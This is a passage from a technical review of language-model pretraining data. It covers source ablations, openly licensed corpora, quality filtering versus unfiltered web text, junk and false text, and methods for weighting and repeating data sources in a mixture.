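Longpre and colleagues tested individual sources by removing them from the Pile. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on what was left, fine-tuned it on question-answering datasets from many domains, and compared its scores with those of a model trained on the full corpus. Removing books or web text lowered scores most, and these sources often helped more than text from the same domain as the questions. The best models used every source, so the team advises developers to include even sources that seem irrelevant to the intended use.

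The results give both sides some support, since books are a curated source and the RefinedWeb paper recommends web text. But the experiment is a limited test of unseen domains, because fine-tuning on each set of questions teaches the model something about that domain before the test. The sources also differ in size, so removing a large one takes away more text as well as a particular kind of text.

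The same team found that filtering by quality raised scores even though it left less text to train on. The filter was a small classifier that rated how closely each document resembled reference text of known quality. Models trained on the filtered text also produced more toxic output. One reason may be that toxicity and low quality are less closely linked than one might expect. Books, for instance, were the most toxic domain in the Pile and one of the best written.

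### Models trained only on chosen sources

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They chose the sources for copyright reasons, accepting only text in the public domain or under an open licence. The corpus includes research papers, patents, parliamentary debates, court decisions, old books, wikis, code and transcripts from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels. It also includes a little web text, which the team found by searching 52 crawls for pages with Creative Commons licences. They then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those whose entire content had such a licence.

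They filtered the text, removed duplicates and adjusted the share of each source, then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens. They trained identical models on other corpora, including the Pile, OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) and FineWeb (carefully filtered web text).

The FineWeb model scored best on most benchmarks, which supports the case for filtered web text. The Common Pile model scored best on MMLU and ARC, which use exam-style questions, and beat the Pile model on all but two benchmarks. But it did significantly worse than the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb models on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA, which test everyday common sense.

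Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their corpus lacks relevant text. They cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on coverage of topics such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are rare in openly licensed sources. If they are right, the result is an accidental leave-one-domain-out test, in which thirty varied sources didn't fully prepare the model for a domain nearly absent from all of them, much as a large set of photographs didn't prepare CLIP for drawings. Even OSCAR, with little filtering, did better on these tests, presumably because ordinary web pages cover everyday life.

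The team also trained a larger model, Comma, which has 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using about $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. They compared it with models of the same size, such as Meta's first Llama, that were trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. Comma scored higher on more than half of the benchmarks and was well ahead on coding, but again trailed on HellaSwag and PIQA.

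This second comparison is less controlled than the one at 1.7 billion parameters, because the rival models differ in design and training recipe as well as data. They are also older, and their developers didn't have the filtering tools that Kandpal and colleagues used. Not all of the rival models were trained only on web text. Longpre and colleagues count 82% of the first Llama's training text as coming from the web, and the rest from books, Wikipedia, code and other chosen sources.

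Curated sources run short of text as compute grows. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues went through the same mixture about twice, which meant up to 16 passes through some sources. This version was still competitive with Llama 2 and other models with the same training budget, but they think the repetition probably held it back. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most benchmarks. They point out that this comparison is unfair to Comma, but nobody could train on that many tokens from the Common Pile without repeating the text many more times.

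### How much compute better data can save

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured what work on public datasets had achieved from 2019 to 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public text corpus for each year, trained small models with combinations of the two, and scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

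At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, training on the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better recipes (model design and training settings) gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent of each other. Adding separate effects for data and recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

The 12-fold gain compares two kinds of curated text, so it doesn't measure curation against no curation. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 corpora start from crawls of the whole web, and their makers use more refined filters, including classifiers trained to predict which documents will improve a model.

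The newer corpora's larger size probably explains little of the gain. Li and colleagues' reference models use about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, $10^{19}$ FLOPs is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through the older corpus, OpenWebText. The difference must therefore come mainly from the kind of text in each corpus.

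*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) presents GC-LLM, a method that improves text while discarding less of it than ordinary pipelines do. Those pipelines use fixed rules to extract text from a web page's code, then use more rules and a small classifier to decide whether to keep it. GC-LLM replaces both steps with a large language model, which receives a written description of useful training data and either turns the page into clean text or rejects it.

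From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the DCLM pipeline of Li and colleagues, and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, a less strict pipeline. Liang compared models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters by bits per byte. For a text of $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes, this is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2}$$

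Dividing by bytes makes the measure independent of how a model splits text into tokens. GC-LLM's data lowered the measure by up to 12.9% compared with the two other datasets.

Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a chain of three small, fast programs to imitate it. Their decisions about what to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. For the two larger model sizes, the data they selected lowered the best bits per byte by another 5.3% to 9.1%. Liang used the chain to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

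GC-LLM changes both how it extracts text and how it chooses pages, and either change could explain the improvement. The comparison is also with two other curated datasets, so it doesn't show how the raw crawl would have done. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that better text has to mean much less text.

### Removing the filter altogether

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto looked at a different problem in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They wanted to know how good a model can get from a given pool of text $D$ if compute is no object:

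$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \text{loss}(D, M, N)$$

$M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the amount of training. In practice, the team increased both until the scores stopped improving or the compute ran out. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random Common Crawl samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and makes repeated data less harmful.

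The smallest pool had five filtered versions. Each was made by filtering the sample itself, rather than comparing the sample with a full-sized filtered dataset, so the ratio of filtered to unfiltered data stayed about the same as for the whole crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
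| Repetition | Documents without many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

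The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with any of the first four filters than with the unfiltered pool, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did worse on the unfiltered pool at first but, given enough training, did better on it than on any filtered version. The larger the model, the sooner this happened. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

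DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage with 14 million tokens, which is very few for a model of this size, so the team gave it 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still won when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

It is surprising that the English filter lost, because it removes 72% of the text and all the tests were in English. The discarded pages might have helped because other languages teach a model something useful, or because the classifier removed some English text by mistake. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

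The team then compared the unfiltered crawl with the RefinedWeb filter on larger pools. The next table shows roughly when a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool beat the same model's best result with RefinedWeb. The last two columns follow from the number of passes and the usual compute formula.

| Size of unfiltered pool | Passes needed | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
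| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs |

A pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For models with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered pool eventually did better than the filtered one at the smallest pool size, but never at the largest.

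### Adding junk on purpose

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues mixed two kinds of junk into the 670-million-token pool. One was random strings. They invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. The other was extra Common Crawl documents with the words shuffled into random order. In the most extreme mixture, shuffled documents outweighed the original pool eight to one.

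Both kinds of junk made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the gap shrank as models grew. With random strings, larger models came close to their loss on the clean pool. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled documents than on the clean pool in every mixture except the eight-to-one version, where the loss was still falling when training stopped.

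Shuffled documents still carry information because they show which words occur together. If "France" and "Paris" often appear in the same documents, a model can learn that they are connected, even without grammar. The shuffled documents were also new to the model, while further training on the clean pool repeated text it had already seen.

The advantage disappeared at the first word of a document. A model has no evidence of whether a document is shuffled until it has read some of it, so its first prediction has to allow for both possibilities. A few words are usually enough to distinguish the two, and the shuffled text then stops interfering. This suggests that models limit the harm from bad text by recognising it and handling it separately.

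### Why a larger model can afford bad text

Mohri and colleagues illustrate this idea with a much simpler model, called matrix factorisation. Suppose that data come from $k$ tasks and that task $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$. In each task, the output $Y$ depends on the input $X$ through a single pattern:

$$Y = u_i v_i^{\top} X + \text{noise}$$

Here $v_i$ picks out the feature of the input that matters, and $u_i$ is the output that this feature produces. Inputs from different tasks don't overlap, so it is always possible to tell the tasks apart. The model is a matrix $UV^{\top}$ of rank $r$, which means that it can store at most $r$ independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

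$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{the noise that no model can predict}$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. The best model stores the $r$ strongest and loses the rest. A pattern is stronger when its task is more common or has a clearer signal.

For example, suppose two tasks, one useful and one junk, have equally clear signals and unrelated outputs, and 90% of the data are junk. The squared strengths of the junk and useful patterns are then in the ratio 9 to 1. A model of rank 1 stores only the junk pattern and learns nothing about the useful task, so filtering out the junk helps a lot. A model of rank 2 stores both patterns, so filtering doesn't help.

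This fits the finding that small models need filtered data and large ones may not. However, the calculation assumes unlimited data. It can explain why junk stops doing harm, but not why shuffled documents help or why the unfiltered pool does better only after several passes. Real text also doesn't divide so neatly into tasks with separate inputs.

### Projecting the result to the whole web

Li and colleagues' full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the largest pool in these experiments. Mohri and colleagues projected that the full crawl would need about $10^{30}$ FLOPs of training compute to beat its RefinedWeb version. They got roughly the same figure whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool.

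The two projections give similar compute figures but imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ FLOPs would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for roughly 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement on compute is weaker confirmation than it looks, because at most one of these models could be typical of what developers will build.

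Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 2,000 times less than the projected crossing. They also cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. The projected crossing applies only to the RefinedWeb filter and to transformers that use all their parameters for every token. A larger sample of the web has more duplicates than a small one, and newer crawls have more AI-generated text. Uncurated text might need far more compute to outperform text from a better filter, such as GC-LLM, or might never do so.

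### Scarce compute or scarce text

Patel and Han found large gains from better data at $10^{19}$ FLOPs. In Mohri and colleagues' smallest pool, a billion-parameter model did better without the RefinedWeb filter once compute reached about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, a smaller budget. So whether filtering helps depends on how much compute a developer has relative to the available text, not on compute alone.

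With $10^{19}$ FLOPs, a developer can train on about 6 billion tokens, or roughly one in 40,000 of the tokens in Common Crawl. Filtering has no downside in that case, because it improves the text used for training and the model could never have been trained on the discarded pages anyway. If only 670 million tokens are available, the same compute is enough to train on all of them several times. Filtering then replaces new text with more repeats, and mediocre new text may be more useful than a tenth pass over good text.

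Many experiments fall in between. *ReScraper* (2026), which combines the extraction and cleaning of web text, started with a pool of 17.69 billion tokens, which its small cleaning model reduced to 7.44 billion. The smallest training run used 8.2 billion tokens, or about one pass through the cleaned text. The largest used 55.9 billion, which is 7.5 passes through the cleaned text but only about three through the original.

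*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German web text, cites an earlier finding that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass through an unfiltered dataset ten times larger. That comparison uses equal amounts of training, so it doesn't cover several passes through the larger dataset, where Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage shifts to unfiltered text. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), better datasets don't necessarily hold up better under repetition, and the outcome depends on how a developer divides compute between a larger model and longer training.

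Some developers already loosen their filters for longer runs. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. When NVIDIA trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, those trained on a high-quality part of the dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than those trained on DCLM's data. The full dataset only matched DCLM's data on MMLU, but it had four times as much unique real text. NVIDIA used it for a run of 15 trillion tokens, and the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, though by only half a point on average across ten tasks.

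Loosening the filter is more practical than dropping it. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Qwen3's would need more than nine passes through it. A looser filter eases this shortage at compute budgets far below $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Patel and Han, discussing their own result, similarly expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity and often train for much longer than is compute-efficient.

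### Different tests can favour different data

The two sides also measured success differently. Patel and Han used benchmark scores, while Mohri and colleagues mainly used loss on three text datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Cosmopedia (synthetic text). Mohri and colleagues also checked three benchmarks, and those results were much noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

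A filter can improve benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting good text. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues that found this pattern with quality classifiers. This may be because such classifiers favour text that resembles exam questions and explanations, or because they let more of the test itself into the training data. The summary of work by Godey and colleagues on Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* reports that neural quality filters "amplify benchmark contamination". Part of the 12-fold gain from data might therefore reflect a closer match with the benchmarks, though nobody has measured how much.

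The loss tests are biased towards training sets with broad coverage of the web, because C4 and FineWeb-Edu both come from the web. This bias is smaller than it first appears, because both datasets are filtered. If resemblance to the test data were all that mattered, a filtered training set should have beaten the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered pool also won on Cosmopedia, which isn't web text.

None of these tests covers the domains that a collection of chosen sources would probably supply, such as legal text, patents or computer code. A model trained on unfiltered text could predict web pages better than one trained on filtered text and still do badly on court rulings. The 546 domains that Magnusson and colleagues collected would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train models on the raw crawl, a filtered crawl and a corpus of chosen sources, using the best model size and amount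 of training for each, and then compare their losses on each domain.

Mohri and colleagues' result also applies only to removing text. A developer who accepts it can still add chosen sources to an unfiltered crawl, and there is some reason to do so, because Longpre and colleagues found that the best models used every source.

### Irrelevant text and false text

Random strings only waste a model's capacity, whereas many documents claiming that the capital of France is Copenhagen would teach it a false fact. Mohri and colleagues expect a larger model to learn that error too, because the false sentence looks just like a true one and the model has no basis for treating it separately.

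They show the difference with another simple model. Suppose a trained model answers question $x$ by looking at similar training examples $x_i$, giving each a weight $s(x, x_i)$ according to its similarity. The probability of answer $y$ is that answer's share of the total weight:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i} s(x, x_i)}$$

Irrelevant text has a similarity close to zero, so it barely affects either sum, but false text on the same subject has a high similarity and reduces the weight on the correct answer.

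Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer before filtering. If a filter keeps a share $b$ of the relevant correct examples and a share $a$ of the relevant wrong ones, it lowers the loss by

$$-\ln\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

This is positive only if $a$ is smaller than $b$, so the filter has to keep a larger share of the true statements than of the false ones. Suppose 90% of the relevant text is correct. A filter that keeps 50% of the correct text and 10% of the wrong text raises the probability of the right answer to 98%. A stricter filter that keeps 1% of the correct text and 2% of the wrong text lowers it to 82%. Rules about stop words or repeated lines have no obvious connection with truth, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing may let through well-written falsehoods.

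To see how common false text is, the team searched Common Crawl for documents with keywords from MMLU questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini compare each document with the correct answer. Most documents neither supported nor contradicted it. On average, 2.80 documents supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it in medical genetics, compared with 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy and 5.89 and 0.00 in world religions. A model that weighted these documents equally would favour the right answer by at least twelve to one, so even a perfect filter could improve it only slightly.

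Mohri and colleagues describe this study as very brief, and it covered exam subjects with rare keywords. False claims may be much more common on subjects such as diets, miracle cures or political conspiracies, where many people write and few check their facts. A source chosen for its accuracy could be more valuable on those subjects than the experiments with random strings and shuffled words suggest.

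## How should small sources be weighted and repeated?

A developer who trains on several sources has to decide how often to draw from each. If the developer sets no weights, a program that picks items at random from the pooled data will draw from each source in proportion to its size. This is why more than half of GEOM's training was on printed characters.

The mixture weights also determine how many times the model sees each item. If a source has $n_i$ items and receives a share $p_i$ of $T$ draws, then

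$$\text{epochs}_i = \frac{p_i\,T}{n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}}$$

The second formula is one simple way to set the shares. A power $\tau$ of 1 makes them proportional to size, 0 makes them equal, and 0.5 is a compromise that makes them proportional to the square root of size. The table shows the results of all three for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items, with 111,000 draws in total.

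| Power | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional to size) | 0.9% of draws, 1 epoch | 9.0%, 1 epoch | 90.1%, 1 epoch |
| 0.5 (square root) | 7.1%, 7.8 epochs | 22.3%, 2.5 epochs | 70.6%, 0.78 epochs |
| 0 (equal) | 33.3%, 37 epochs | 33.3%, 3.7 epochs | 33.3%, 0.37 epochs |

Giving each dataset an equal share of training repeats the smallest set 37 times and uses only about a third of the largest. A run ten times as long would repeat the smallest set 370 times. Real mixtures usually repeat small sources less. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 trained for 3.4 epochs on its Wikipedia text and less than one epoch on its Common Crawl text.

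### Learning weights from a small model

The creators of The Pile set the weights of its 22 domains by judgement. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, let a small model choose them instead. They trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default weights, then a second model of the same size, called the proxy. If the proxy's loss on a domain is well above the reference model's, the domain contains something learnable that the proxy hasn't learned yet. This gap is the excess loss, $\lambda_i$. After each step, the program increases the weights $\alpha_i$ of domains with a large gap:

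$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{\lambda_j}}$$

For example, if two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their weights would change to about 60% and 40%. A small correction stops any weight from reaching zero, and each domain's final weight is its average over all steps.

A model with 8 billion parameters trained with these weights scored 6.5 points higher on average than one trained with the default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on all 22 domains, even those whose share had shrunk. The share of Pile-CC, a set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. YouTube subtitles went from 0.4% to 5.0%, so training made about twelve times as many passes through them. But a proxy with a billion parameters gave the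 largest increase to a different web source, so the method doesn't always produce the same weights.

DoReMi can't aim at a domain missing from training, because it only compares losses on the training domains. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, designed a method that can. It uses gradients, lists of numbers that describe how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The method works as follows:

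1. Start a proxy model with 82 million parameters, giving every training domain the same weight.
2. Draw some text from each training domain and from the target domain, and calculate the gradient of the loss on each.
3. Score each training domain $j$ by how well its gradient lines up with the target's: $W_j = \langle \nabla \ell_j, \nabla \ell_{\text{target}} \rangle$.
4. Multiply each domain's weight by $\exp(\eta W_j/\mu)$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
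5. Update the proxy using the training domains' gradients, with the new weights. The target's gradient never changes the proxy directly.
6. Repeat for 10,000 steps, average the weights over all of them, and use the result to train the full model.

The score in step 3 comes from estimating the effect of a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ changes the target loss by approximately $-\eta\sum_j \alpha_j W_j$, so training on a domain with a high score also helps with the target. The setting $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. If three equally weighted domains scored 2, 0 and −1, and $\eta/\mu$ were 0.5, their new weights would be 63%, 23% and 14%.

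### How well the learned weights transfer

The conference version, *DOGE* (2024), tested the method on SlimPajama, a cleaned text corpus with seven domains. It left out each domain in turn and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the other six. The table gives perplexity on the missing domain, where lower is better. The last column is for a model trained on all seven domains in equal shares.

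| Target domain | Equal weights | DoGE weights | Equal, then fine-tuned on target | DoGE, then fine-tuned on target | Target included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 18.9 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Books | 82.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| C4 | 89.6 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Common Crawl | 81.7 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 67.1 |
| GitHub code | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 16.9 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
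| Wikipedia | 58.0 | 53.9 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 17.6 |

DoGE improves on equal weights for all seven targets, but the size of the gain depends on whether the collection already has text similar to the target. When C4 is the target, 72% of the weight goes to Common Crawl. Both consist of web pages, so C4 is hardly a new domain. When GitHub is the target, most of the help comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code. The collection has no source that similar to Wikipedia, and better weights lower perplexity on Wikipedia by only four points, whereas fine-tuning on some Wikipedia text lowers it by almost forty.

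DoGE also needs samples of the target to calculate the gradients, so the target is not completely unseen. The team made 50 million tokens of each target available. A developer with that much text might prefer to train on it, although the table shows that the two approaches work well together.

Equal weights are harder to beat when the aim is to do well on all the training domains. With a 684-million-parameter model, Fan and colleagues got an average perplexity of 15.8 from DoGE's weights and 16.5 from equal weights. DoReMi's weights gave 17.2, or 16.1 when its two small models trained for five times as long.

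### Choosing data for unknown tasks

A developer who doesn't know the target can't calculate its gradient. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes favouring data with a lot of learnable structure, on the theory that a model can reuse it elsewhere. Its measure, epiplexity, is roughly the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. Random strings never lower the loss, and trivial text lowers it almost at once, so both have a small area. Text that the model keeps learning from for a long time has a large area. The paper's method, EpiSelect, forecasts each domain's loss curve during training and draws more data from the domains expected to add the most area.

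The team trained models on 15 billion tokens from a version of the Common Pile with more even domain sizes, then averaged their accuracy on ten benchmark tasks. With 1.3 billion parameters, EpiSelect scored 43.3%, compared with 42.2% for sampling in proportion to size and 42.8% for ADO, a leading selection method. With 124 million parameters, EpiSelect scored 39.5%, proportional sampling 38.7% and ADO 39.4%. Each figure is a mean of three runs. The gains are small, and EpiSelect's lead over ADO at the smaller model size is well within the variation between runs.

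The title's "out-of-distribution" refers to benchmark tasks that the models hadn't trained on. The team left no domain out of training, so we can't infer much from the scores about how the models would do on an unseen domain, as in the leave-one-domain-out tests. The evidence that epiplexity predicts transfer is also weak. Across models trained on five separate domains of The Pile, its correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.88, but five points can easily produce a high correlation by chance.

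The same team found that a model trained only on Pile-CC outperformed one trained on data that ADO selected from the whole Pile. DoReMi gave Pile-CC 61% of the weight, so part of its gain may come from using more web text. A method that does well on The Pile may therefore help little on a more balanced collection.

### Predicting the best mixture for a larger model

DoReMi and DoGE assume that weights learned with a small model will suit a larger one. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, looked for a formula that predicts the larger model's loss directly. With mixture weights $h_1,\dots,h_k$, $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, it is

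$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The term with the weights measures how well the mixture suits the target, and $C_i$ and $\gamma_i$ describe how useful domain $i$ is. Every letter except $N$, $D$ and $h_i$ is a constant that the team estimated from small runs. A developer can then search for the weights with the lowest predicted loss. The target can be a domain that isn't in the training data, as long as the developer has some text from it to measure the loss on.

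For text, the team trained models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 4 to 46 billion tokens, using many mixtures of SlimPajama's seven domains. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens with domain weights that the small runs hadn't used. The average error ranged from 0.3% on C4 to 4.5% on Wikipedia.

They also trained four 7-billion-parameter models to compare ways of choosing the weights. For one model, the target was OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality examples that wasn't in the training data.

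| How the weights were chosen | Median score on a set of benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 58 | 37 |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the training domains | 56 | 32 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 |
| Proportional to size | 52 | 25 |

Together, the small runs used about four times as much compute as one of these 7-billion-parameter runs. That is worthwhile only if the final model is much larger or the team reuses the results. Later tests suggested that far fewer runs would be enough, with about 10 different mixtures for four domains and 20 for six or eight.

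In the formula above, the best weights are the same at every scale, because the term that contains them doesn't involve $N$ or $D$. Shukor and colleagues also tried a version in which the best weights can change with scale, but its predictions for the large text models were worse on five of the seven domains. Both versions assume that no domain runs out of data, which is unrealistic for a small dataset. A 10-million-token dataset with a 1% share of a 150-billion-token run would go through 150 epochs.

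### Why short trials can recommend the wrong weights

The best mixture weights in a short trial can be very different from those in the full run, because the full run repeats small sources more often. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and measured the loss on other WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with 232 million tokens did best when it trained only on WikiText, for two epochs. Using only WikiText in the full run of 3.74 billion tokens would have meant 32 epochs. The full run did best with 15% WikiText, or about five epochs.

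Their solution is to shrink the small dataset along with the trial. If the full run has $T$ tokens and gives a share $h$ to a dataset of $n$ tokens, a trial that uses a fraction $1/S$ of both has the same number of epochs:

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{T\,h}{n}$$

With a sixteenth of WikiText, the share chosen from the same short trial was within 10 percentage points of the best one, instead of 85 points away. Results with medical abstracts were similar. The correction failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 epochs of WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of the dataset was probably too little text for it to learn from. With three sources, one trial was not enough, but two were enough to find the best mixture for a model with 757 million parameters.

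### Is four epochs the limit?

The common rule of thumb that developers can repeat data about four times comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated an entire training set. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), up to four epochs worked almost as well as new text, meaningful gains continued to about 16, and gains ended at around 40. Repeating data beyond four epochs can therefore still help, though the repeated text is clearly less valuable than new text.

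Sedova and colleagues studied mixtures in which only a scarce source repeats while the rest of the text is always new. Across more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of epochs for the scarce source often reached 15 to 20. New text from the other source keeps the model learning and makes it less likely to memorise the scarce one. The team describes the value of $r$ epochs of a scarce dataset as equivalent to this much new data:

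$$D_{\text{effective}} = D_{\text{unique}}\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r_1$, which the team estimates from its runs, controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If it were 10, four epochs would be worth about 3.6 epochs of new text, 20 would be worth 9.5, and no number of epochs could be worth more than 11. The full scaling law also includes a penalty for giving the scarce source a large share, so it can predict when more repetition will raise the loss.

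In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found much lower limits on repetition. They mixed web text with one specialist source at a time and tried one to seven epochs. The best number of epochs was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Sources with a lower loss generally tolerated more repetition.

The two results may differ because of how large the scarce source was relative to the whole run. In the experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues, its unique text made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens, so seven epochs of the largest set would fill 70% of the run and leave little room for web text. Some of the sets Sedova's team used were far smaller. Their 50 million tokens of German were about 0.1% of the planned run for a 539-million-parameter model, so 20 epochs took up 2% of training. When they used much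 larger specialist sets in another experiment, the best number of epochs fell below seven.

Relative size can't be the whole explanation, because the best number of epochs hardly changed between 2.5% and 10%. The training schedule also matters. Most developers shrink the training steps towards the end of a run, and Li, Gu and colleagues found that models tolerated more repetition if the shrinking started later.

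For the same amount of training, larger models overfit sooner and do best with fewer epochs. If training grows in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs rises slightly. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, and suggests that adding similar text without repeats may reduce the problem.

How well the four-epoch rule holds also varies by domain. When Li, Gu and colleagues kept a domain's share fixed and replaced new text with repeats, four epochs of mathematics text worked nearly as well as four times as much new mathematics text. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply after two epochs.

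Another of their results may matter more for generalising to new domains. Replacing new mathematics text with two or four epochs of a smaller set hardly changed the loss on arXiv papers and news. Repetition seems mainly to harm performance on the repeated domain, at least at these moderate levels and with plenty of web text in the mixture.

### Equal shares or shares by size?

A developer with several scarce sources has to decide which to repeat most. Sedova's team trained 101-million-parameter models on a mix of general web text, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They gave the two specialist sources, Wikipedia and the papers, either equal shares or shares proportional to their size. The average loss on the two sources was lower with proportional shares when specialist data were scarce, and with equal shares when they were plentiful.

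This fits the example with three datasets. Giving sources equal shares repeats the smaller one more often, which becomes harmful once the model has seen it many times. When there is plenty of data, neither source repeats enough to cause much harm, and equal shares keep the larger one from making up most of the training data.

The team then used a scaling law, fitted to mixtures with one scarce source, to predict the best number of epochs for each source separately. The predictions were 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. A model trained this way did better than the best one with proportional shares. These predictions are for particular dataset sizes, so Wikipedia may not generally tolerate twice as much repetition as scientific papers. Li, Gu and colleagues found a best value of only 3 to 4 epochs for Wikipedia in their setting.

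From the sizes Sedova's team reports, the set of papers appears to have been about five times as large as the Wikipedia set. If so, 35 epochs on Wikipedia and 17 on the papers would make Wikipedia about 29% of the specialist text. Proportional shares would give it 17%, equal shares 50%, and the square-root rule 31%. One result can't establish a general rule, but the square root may be a reasonable starting point for a developer who can't run many trials.

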